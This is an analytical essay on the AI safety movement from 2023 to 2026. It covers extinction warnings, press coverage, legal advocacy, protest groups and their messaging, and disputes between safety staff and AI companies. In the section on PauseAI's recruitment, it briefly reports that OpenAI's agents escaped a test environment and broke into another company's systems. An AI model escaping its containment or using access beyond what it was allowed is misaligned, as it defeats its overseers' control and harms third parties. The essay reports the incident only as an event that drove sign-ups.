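On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, thinks AI could end humanity, but the letter did not use the word "extinction" and also warned of propaganda and job losses. Signatories included Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The number of signatures is uncertain. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports over 50,000 within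 two months, but a December 2024 citation of the letter gives about 33,700. The institute may have removed names it could not verify.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, published on 30 May, called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to Goudarzi (2023), more than 350 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. Neither Altman nor Hassabis had signed the March letter, which asked their companies to stop some of their most important work, whereas the May statement did not commit them to any specific action.

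A signature is weak evidence that someone expects extinction. Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, emailed 143 early signatories of the March letter. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a pause, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". People had signed to make companies more cautious, get regulators to act or alert the public. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, thought nothing else would have attracted so much attention.

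The students wrote the paper for a course and let interviewees approve how they were portrayed. The three-quarters who did not reply may have signed for other reasons. But a politician who took the signatures to mean that thousands of experts endorsed the extinction scenario would clearly have been wrong. The May statement is harder to misread, but someone who thought extinction very unlikely could still sign it, since it lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which are also unlikely to kill everyone.

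Journalists noticed the word "extinction". On the day of the second statement, CNN (2023) began its media newsletter with "Human extinction. Think about that for a second." Columbia Journalism Review reported the suspicion that industry leaders were exaggerating the threat to look both all-powerful and responsible. The linguist Emily Bender compared them to people who shout about a monster to distract from their data theft and energy use. Such motives may explain why some executives signed, but they are a poor explanation for Hinton's signature, because he had just left Google to speak freely about the risks.

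### From statements to speeches and laws

It would be easy to conclude that the statements put extinction on the political agenda. The dates make this less certain:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Congress passes the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which defines existential risk as a risk that could result in human extinction |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter |
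| 16 May 2023 | Altman testifies to Congress about the risks of AI |
| 25 May 2023 | The Guardian reports that Downing Street has acknowledged an "existential" risk from AI for the first time |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement |
| September 2023 | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quotes the statement in the European Parliament |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety |
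| November 2023 | Britain holds its AI Safety Summit |

*Existential Advocacy*, Bliss's study of lawyers who work on existential risk, includes several of these events in a longer list of government actions. The American act came before both statements. Downing Street's acknowledgement came five days before the second, just after the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Company heads could therefore raise the subject with a government directly, without a campaign by non-profits.

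Von der Leyen's speech is the clearest example of the warning spreading, because she repeated the statement's own words. The claim's influence on binding rules is harder to trace. Biden's order dealt with safety testing and with chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats, which worry many people who have never considered an AI takeover. The European Union had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The final version has special rules for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer may exceed this threshold but then has extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks, although Bliss describes the rules as limits on training.

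The warnings also met resistance from the editors of *Nature*, who wanted people to stop talking about a future doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial, argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In Britain, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But the committee did not rule out a catastrophe and noted that there might be no early warning of one, which put its position closer to the reply than to the editorial.

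### What newspapers reported

The press had covered the subject for years before the statements. A University of Nottingham blog post reported more than 2,000 English-language news items on AI and existential risk since 2005, with a marked rise from about 2017. ChatGPT then changed the tone of AI coverage in general. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares 5,846 articles from 18 news sites before and after the chatbot's release. Language about warnings made up a much larger share of the coverage afterwards, and writers more often mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying whether they meant lost jobs, the end of the world or something else.

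The largest count of which risks the press covered comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected English-language news articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and used a language model to find and classify the harms mentioned in them. It found harms in 16,312 articles from 27 countries:

| Type of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
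|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, weapons instructions | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

An article could mention several types, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. Discrimination appeared in 13 per cent, almost twice the share for existential risk. Existential risk appeared nearly four times as often as environmental harm, so campaigners on data centres have more reason to complain about the balance than campaigners on biased algorithms. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 per cent). It appeared in about 1,180 articles, or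 just under 3 per cent of the 42,853 articles about AI that the researchers could download.

These figures have some weaknesses. The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, often because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge readers may be under-represented. When they checked 1,060 of the model's classifications, about 15 per cent were plainly wrong. The totals also count a front-page story and a passing mention equally, and they cover nearly three years of news, so extinction could have dominated for a few weeks in mid-2023 without changing them much.

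Many media scholars have complained that journalists rely on the AI industry for sources. Reuters Institute's overview of such research, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, largely agrees. A German study, *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, found a more even balance. It covered 905 articles on text-generating AI, published in ten newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024, and recorded 1,247 appearances by people who made a statement about the technology. Business accounted for 30.1 per cent of these appearances, science for 29.8 per cent and politics for only 11.9 per cent. Musk appeared 33 times and Altman 32 times, together only about 5 per cent of the total.

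The balance was less even among people with expertise in the technology. About 41 per cent of them knew how to build it, and most of that group worked for AI or software companies. Only 20 per cent could explain or investigate it scientifically, while 25 per cent spoke about its ethics. Two coders agreed only moderately on these categories. In April 2023, just after the pause letter, developers and people who discussed ethics overtook ordinary users, who had dominated the early coverage. Lüders and colleagues suggest that the letter made journalists look for people who could assess the technology. The timing fits this explanation, but people who discussed ethics became prominent again that summer without any obvious event to explain it.

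None of these studies counted how often reporters disclosed a speaker's ties to effective altruism or its funders. Lüders and colleagues recorded where people worked, so a university professor with a grant from Open Philanthropy would have counted only as a scientist.

### Did extinction displace other harms?

The best evidence on whether talk of extinction displaces concern about present harms still comes from three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which people stayed worried about present problems after reading dramatic warnings. The experiments had 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. Some people read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants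 then rated what AI could do and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

As expected, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points. One result from the second experiment did suggest distraction. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and in the third, larger experiment the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual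 5 per cent threshold three or four would look significant by luck even if none were true.

The experiments measured only what people worried about, and participants could give every risk a high rating. To find out whether extinction displaced other subjects in the press or politics, researchers could count the stories or parliamentary questions about each harm every week and check whether the number about discrimination fell below its previous trend when the number about extinction rose.

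Some advocates doubt that warning of extinction is a good way to interest the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such messages have failed to produce lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the warnings to their own lives. They found more concern when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which seeks to raise public concern about AI. This gives them a practical reason to want the right answer, but they may also have a stake in the kind of campaign they recommend.

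### Weiss-Blatt's criticism of the press

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied technology journalism for two decades, accuses reporters of leaving out where the warnings come from. In her Freethink article *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she argues that the rationalist and effective altruist movements drove the fear of extinction, and that news stories seldom named them or their largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. She also wants journalists who report on the Future of Life Institute's lobbying to mention that it received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021.

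Weiss-Blatt is right that readers should know about this funding. If a newspaper would name the oil company behind a study of climate change, it should name the foundation behind a study of AI risk. Some reporters already do. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discloses that the organisation behind a survey of AI researchers had received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Weiss-Blatt gives no figure for how often others leave such funding out. A researcher could find out fairly easily by taking a sample of stories that quote extinction warnings, looking up each speaker's funding, and checking whether the story mentioned it.

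Her own evidence also points to another cause, which is readers' interest in such stories. A *Guardian* journalist said that his article on the worst outcomes of AI had five times as many readers as the one on the best outcomes. An essay in the *Financial Times* on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on its website the day it appeared. Editors who want readers therefore have a reason to publish such stories, whoever funds the people quoted in them.

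Weiss-Blatt wants journalists to ask who is making a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds the person making it. She also tells them to look beyond utopia and apocalypse, avoid describing AI as if it were human, and quote people with more balanced views. These are sensible rules for any prediction about AI, including a company's promise to cure disease. But she applies them mostly to "doomers", because in her view optimists build things while doomers try to stop them. That contrast doesn't account for Anthropic, whose founders are building AI even though they fear it.

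### Lawyers who choose their cause

Some members of the community try to influence governments directly rather than through the press. Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, spent three years studying lawyers and other advocates who want the law to protect humanity from existential risk. He conducted 53 interviews, attended more than 20 conferences and workshops, and observed 59 online meetings of the Legal Priorities Project, which students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School founded in 2020.

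Most lawyers who work for social change start with a cause they care about or a community that asks for help. These advocates start by asking which cause would let them do the most good. Bliss calls their approach the "priorities methodology":

1. They discuss their basic moral aims, such as improving well-being or reducing suffering.
2. They compare causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, the same test that 80,000 Hours uses.
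3. They work backwards from the final goal to the steps that would have to come before it.
4. They compare each possible action with the alternatives, including doing nothing.

The Legal Priorities Project's method of setting priorities can lead it to change them. It first concentrated on engineered pandemics because lawsuits over unsafe laboratories looked feasible, while AI seemed important but hard to influence. It moved to AI when new legal and political opportunities appeared. It hired a Costa Rican human rights lawyer, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer to prepare lawsuits, but later had them advise on legislation instead. Few public interest lawyers plan so carefully; earlier research found that only 14 per cent of their organisations used extensive formal procedures to make decisions.

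Bliss found that the same habits make it hard to build a movement. Successful movements usually offer a clear grievance and a strong emotional reason to act, whereas these lawyers value doubt, dissent and slow reasoning. Many worried that "going broad" would politicise existential risk and weaken their method. But earlier campaigns, such as the one for same-sex marriage in the United States, had won public support before asking judges for bold decisions. Without it, a legal victory may be difficult to obtain or enforce.

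A second difficulty is that the lawyers cannot consult future generations, their main constituency. A civil rights lawyer's clients can say what they want and dismiss a lawyer who ignores them, but people who have not been born can do neither. One interviewee explained that future generations "don't get to chime in because: no time travel". The lawyers must therefore decide for themselves what future generations want, and people alive now may disagree. Lawmakers also asked the lawyers how they could think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat".

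Bliss writes that the advocates took a leading role in many of the government efforts he lists. This is the study's most important claim about influence and the hardest to check, because he promised his subjects confidentiality and describes particular projects only with permission. He discloses that he became a regular participant in the Legal Priorities Project's discussions, agrees that existential risk matters, and invited his subjects to comment on a draft. This probably helped him understand how they think, but it makes him a less independent judge of how much they achieved.

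### Fellows and consultations

A plan that Bliss saw shows that the Legal Priorities Project, at least, intended to get sympathetic people into government. The project wanted policymakers to know and value research on existential risk. Working backwards from that goal, its staff decided to build relationships with policymakers and encourage people in their network to take up careers in policy.

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a funder within the community, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict AI companies now. Horizon describes its fellowship as non-partisan and says it does not promote particular policies.

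A fellow can influence a senator's office without promoting a policy, for example by deciding which experts to invite to a meeting. But congressional offices choose their fellows, and an office that already worries about AI is more likely to want one. If ten offices with fellows introduced six bills on catastrophic risk, and ten offices with similar interests but no fellow introduced five, there would be little evidence that the fellows had led to more bills. The best comparison would be with offices that asked for a fellow and did not get one.

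Public consultations give more people access to policymaking, at least in principle. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey draw on their experience of taking part in consultations in Britain and Canada to describe policymaking as a performance, with stages, roles and ghosts. An official who calls a consultation sets the stage, and academics may be cast as "experts" without much power over what happens next. The ghosts come from hauntology, a term philosophers use for how absent things, such as a lost past or a future that never arrived, still affect the present. Human extinction would fit this description, since it hasn't happened but people already organize meetings about it.

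Powell and McKelvey took part in these consultations and found that hype and a sense of inevitability came to dominate them. As participants, they can describe how a consultation felt, but showing whether it changed a policy would require comparing the drafts from before and after with what people had asked for.

Researchers who studied other material also found a sense of inevitability. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. The research found that journalists were less prone to simple hype than many critics believe, but often treated AI's advance as unavoidable and its results as open. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) examined 31 texts by prominent technology commentators, including 13 enthusiasts and 10 "catastrophists". They argue that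 these writers make AI seem to act on its own and leave too little room for democratic decisions. This is a fair criticism of anyone who says that nobody can stop AI, but it poorly describes the March 2023 letter, whose authors asked companies to stop and governments to step in if they refused.

### What would show influence?

Much of the evidence about the community's power shows only that its members were present. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has written that its ideas heavily influenced leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, which Weiss-Blatt quotes as an admission. Habryka points out that Shane Legg posted on the forum early on and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, attended a rationalist workshop in 2015. Attending a workshop proves contact but not influence, because people who already took AGI seriously were the most likely to go.

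Stronger evidence would show that a decision would have been different without the community. The lawyers in Bliss's study apply this standard to themselves. Before commenting on a planned United Nations declaration on future generations, they debated at length whether their comments would change anything and what else they could do with the time. A historian could ask the same question about the community's influence, using evidence such as shared wording, as in von der Leyen's speech, drafts that changed after a meeting, or officials who had opposed a measure and explain what changed their minds.

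By this test, the community almost certainly influenced how politicians talked about AI in 2023, and it plausibly also helped bring about the British summit. Its influence on laws is less clear, because fear of weapons and cyberattacks, rivalry with China, and the sudden success of ChatGPT would all have pushed governments towards some rules for advanced AI anyway.

### The reception in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. Altman, Hassabis and Musk, who also head leading AI companies, supported him, according to Axios. This went further than the warning Altman and Hassabis had endorsed in 2023, which did not call for a pause.

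The White House was less receptive. On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He softened this in November, telling reporters he did not mind "guardrails" as long as the United States did not fall far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". The companies' leaders had easy access to politicians but had not obtained the rules they asked for.

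In November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside tests and let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. In 2023, critics on the left had similarly accused executives of using warnings of extinction to make themselves look responsible.

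The accusation of capture is more plausible for some parts of the plan than for others. Large companies can afford assessments and tests more easily than small ones, so requiring them could protect Anthropic from new competitors, although Amodei proposed these rules only for developers of the most advanced models. A compulsory wait would be an odd rule to suggest if capture were the aim, because it would hurt the leading company most, and Anthropic is one of the leaders.

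## Protest groups, company employees and the dispute over a mass movement

Amodei and the lawyers in Bliss's study took their proposals to people who already held power, as the AI safety community has done for most of its history. Since 2023 several groups have tried to win over the public instead, and members of the community disagree about whether this helps.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the older strategy the "inside game". That strategy's successes include Biden's executive order and parts of the EU's AI Act, but Trump cancelled the order and the EU has moved to weaken and delay the act. Election spending is another way to pressure politicians. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that committees backing AI safety had become a major source of money before the US midterm elections, while their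 largest opponent received no new donations for a quarter.

### The groups

Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* covers the first three groups in this table. The fourth, Pull The Plug, appears in *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Transformer's report on a London march in February 2026.

| Group | Origin | Demand | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in 2023 | A pause in training the most powerful general AI, eventually under a treaty | Lawful protests, letters to politicians |
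| ControlAI | Began in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture | Government action against the risk of extinction | Briefings for politicians, advertising, paid videos |
| Stop AI | Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 | An end to the race to build AGI | Blockades, hunger strikes, interrupted events |
| Pull The Plug | Harry Atkinson, who had worked in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, started it around the beginning of 2026 | Citizens' assemblies with binding power over how AI develops | Marches, interrupted events |

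PauseAI has spread furthest of the protest groups. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes write that it works in more than 15 countries and has cost less than $600,000 since 2023, excluding PauseAI US, a separate organisation. That is about $200,000 a year, or under 0.04 per cent of the estimated $554 million that funders gave AI safety in 2025.

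Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, and da Rui warned that PauseAI's money would run out in October 2026. The British branch had funding only until the end of June, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. PauseAI was still active after both dates. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that hundreds joined its march in November. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts attendance at a PauseAI rally on 21 November, probably the same event, at around 1,000. PauseAI's London protest in the summer of 2025 had attracted a few dozen people. Volunteers can march without paid staff, so the higher turnout doesn't show that PauseAI has solved its money problem. Four days after the rally, Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, still described such groups as very underfunded and in need of money within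 weeks.

ControlAI, which holds no demonstrations, flew a blimp over Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and has persuaded British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on the risk of extinction. It also pays popular video makers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that ControlAI's own YouTube videos had just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, whereas a single paid collaboration had 1.6 million. View counts don't measure how many viewers agreed with the message.

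### Why Stop AI broke away

Kirchner and Reichstadter met through PauseAI but left because they wanted to break the law in protest, which the group does not let its members do. Reichstadter already had experience of such protest. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes Reichstadter's two-week hunger strike over climate change in 2022 and the 28 hours he spent on top of a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion.

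In February 2025 police arrested Reichstadter and two others for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. That September he held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, taking only vitamins and electrolytes, to demand that the company stop racing towards AGI. The press covered the strike, but Anthropic did not respond.

Stop AI also targeted others in the AI safety community. In the same month as the arrests, one of its protesters jumped on stage at an Effective Altruism Global conference and called the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a murderer. Shah runs a global health charity and chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in how Anthropic is governed. Many effective altruists would see his role as a way to make an AI company more careful, but the protester evidently thought it made him complicit. Another protester shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, who has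 also warned that AI could cause human extinction.

One of Stop AI's best-known supporters was Émile Torres, who appeared on its podcast and wore its T-shirt. Torres and Reichstadter agree that nobody should build AGI, but the alliance is strange. Reichstadter told Morgan that AI could become powerful enough "to control the world", and Torres treats such fears as part of the TESCREAL view of AGI.

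### Which messages make people act

Scholars of social movements use the word "framing" for how activists present a problem so that others will join them. The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford divided framing into three tasks: explaining what is wrong, proposing a remedy, and giving people a reason to take part. PauseAI describes an alarming problem and proposes a simple remedy. Giving people a reason to take part is harder, because someone who believes that AI could kill everyone may still doubt that joining a march will help prevent it.

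In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, tested several ways of presenting the harms of AI. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post about the trial, the group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms, then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

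The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the lab scored every harm relative to the most effective one. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of readers would act, and a relative scale can make a small difference in behaviour look very large. More than a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence than saying you might sign, but it takes only a moment. A quarter of the sample is about 870 people, nearly three times the crowd at the London march in February, and probably few of them would have spent a Saturday marching. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab listed the risk that messages that work in an experiment might fail outside it.

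*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the second test, an American survey of 1,063 people conducted over two days in October 2025. The team wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Jobs did best on average, followed by children, and existential risk did worst.

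This method forces people to choose, which stops them from rating everything highly. But someone who would never contact a politician still picks a message every time, so the test ranks messages without showing whether any of them would make people act. Focus groups gave reason to doubt the top message. People cared about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

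The abstract claims that existential risk came last "across all demographics", and *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations involved, repeats this. In the paper's results, however, existential risk came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a subject, and a single one about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

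Extinction came last in both tests, which used different methods in different countries, so it is probably a poor opening line for a general audience. The results are less consistent on what should replace it. Jobs ranked first in the United States but scored only 58 in Britain, where the environment ranked first. The American test included no environmental messages.

People can also be wrong about which messages will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a study in which people said they would prefer gentle, polite messages about the climate. When the researchers tested the messages as Facebook advertisements on 350,000 people, urgent instructions and pictures of local flooding worked better.

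PauseAI's recruitment does not match the test results well. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups then doubled to about 100 a week, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. In the week when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, 681 people signed up. Coxon's message was about extinction, but he was also an insider who had just given up his job, a circumstance that surveys cannot reproduce.

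Average willingness may also be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message about jobs leads 300 of every 1,000 readers to sign a petition and one to join a march, while a message about extinction leads 100 to sign and five to march. The jobs message would win most message tests even though the extinction message brought more people to the march. Large experiments can record behaviour, as Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) did when they counted signatures on Change.org in a study of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. To study turnout, a researcher could randomly assign people different invitations to the same march and count who came.

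### Militants, moderates and the attack on Altman's home

The radical flank effect is the influence that a movement's militants have on how others treat its moderates. Militants can make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or discredit everyone who shares their cause. The sociologist Herbert Haines found the first effect in the American civil rights movement, where moderate organisations received more outside money as other activists became more radical.

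Much of the recent British evidence comes from Social Change Lab. Its researcher Cathy Rogers told Transformer about Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021. The public disliked the tactic, but the lab credits it with drawing attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy. The lab's survey work on climate protest, *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss*, is consistent with this account. A study by Rogers, Özden and colleagues of animal rights activists who disrupted the Grand National horse race found more mixed results. All three cases involved disruption, and Rogers expects violence to have different effects because it can taint a whole movement.

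In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Stop AI said that one of its senior members had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group condemned him and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded, although it had once organised a protest with the man.

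On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to Transformer, had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in AI safety also condemned the attack, while many strangers on social media celebrated it. Anyone can join the server, so the messages do not show that PauseAI encouraged him.

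OpenAI's Chris Lehane and other industry figures blamed the inflammatory rhetoric of "doomers". This is an example of the negative flank effect, since the word covers everyone from arsonists to people who publish alignment research. The moderates' best defence is to keep their distance, and some have accepted losses to do so. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement about two weeks after hiring him, because he had once said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories.

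PauseAI has been less consistent. Da Rui and Fournes write that it will not ally itself with anyone they expect to foster violence, and Fournes calls even nonviolent direct action "extremely counterproductive". Yet rf-news' *San Francisco* lists both PauseAI and Stop AI among the organisers of a peaceful march of about 350 people in the city. A supporter could reasonably defend marching with Stop AI, which had reported its own member to the authorities, but a hostile politician would just see that the two groups organised a march together.

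### For and against a mass movement

Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians already hear good arguments about AI but have no reason to act on them. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group and asked for more public support. A politician in her position would have to oppose a powerful industry on a subject that few voters write to her about. Letters and marches would make it safer for her to act. The letters need only show that voters care, because experts can supply the arguments.

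They also want an organisation to be ready before a crisis, since public attention may last only a few weeks. Events in the autumn of 2026 give this view some support. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* had listed five things a movement needs, including a trigger event, and said that AI had not yet had one. When the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation happened, PauseAI had local groups that new volunteers could join.

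Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, wants a much broader alliance. He told Transformer that campaigners should start with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, because Congress will legislate about AI in any case and will listen to whoever turns up. PauseAI and ControlAI have moved some way towards this by signing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside trade unions and religious organisations.

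Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks building a mass movement for AI safety is a mistake. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he points out that useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now demand something unworkable, and supporters tend to treat a change of demand as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can switch from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count deaths, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen, so a movement against it has no agreed way to tell when to change course.

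He also expects other causes to take over the movement. To attract large numbers, it would have to draw on anger about jobs, inequality and technology companies, and politicians could then satisfy its members with laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk. Motives already varied at the London march in February, where one musician proposed licences that would allow only legitimate uses of AI.

Leicht's strongest argument is that if rich donors pay to build a movement, opponents can dismiss all public concern as manufactured. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he thinks the public opposition behind that vote carried weight because it looked spontaneous. Opponents can already point to Pull The Plug, which has an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. Leicht adds that militants help moderates only when the public can tell them apart, which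 is difficult if they share funders and friends. He would prefer separate groups with narrow causes, such as artists worried about copyright.

The two sides disagree partly about what would happen if nobody built a movement. Leicht assumes that public support for regulation would remain broad and credible without one. Da Rui and Fournes think that unorganised support has almost no effect. Both sides can cite ControlAI's work in Britain. According to the forum post about the message trial, a team of three held no marches and persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians to back AI safety measures, but the government's AI bill has stalled.

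PauseAI's answer to the problem of changing demands is less convincing. Da Rui and Fournes say a pause is only a means, and they would support a better policy if one appeared. But they also say a movement needs one clear demand. People who joined to win a pause may not follow them to another policy.

### Safety staff with two loyalties

Other people try to slow AI development while working for the companies that build it. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Most of them probably didn't work on safety, since Olson's estimate implies the companies have only a few hundred safety staff.

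Employees could sign without opposing their employer. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so an employee may want rules for everyone and still want their own company to move fast until those rules exist. The heads of several of these companies backed a slowdown two months later. The letter is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI extends well beyond the safety teams, particularly because slower development could cost the signatories money. It can't show what they would do if the government refused and their employer carried on.

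The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation that is going wrong "exit" and complaining from within "voice". Coxon chose exit and the signatories chose voice. Voice works only if employees can use it without losing their jobs, which is why a dispute at OpenAI in October attracted attention.

On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, although talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the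 three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might tell an evaluator something it needed to know and break a confidentiality rule by doing so. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what information the three passed on and what permission they had. Knowing how OpenAI has punished similar breaches unrelated to safety would also help. If it usually gave a warning, the researchers' account would be more believable.

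Whoever is right in this case, an evaluator needs candid information from staff, but the employer decides what is confidential and can dismiss people who misjudge the limit. Cautious employees will therefore say less than the rules allow. The employer and evaluator would reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on written rules for what staff may tell the evaluator.

People outside the companies have divided loyalties too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many AI safety advocates risk being "too cozy" with AI companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. In November, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* argued that researchers avoid criticising Anthropic for fear of losing grants or jobs. The fear is plausible, given how much Anthropic's founders have promised to give away. But the newsletter overstates the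 case by calling Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the field's only funder, because Coefficient Giving still provides more than half of the field's estimated funding. The center, whose director advises the rival company xAI, also organised a statement against Anthropic that more than 1,000 people signed.
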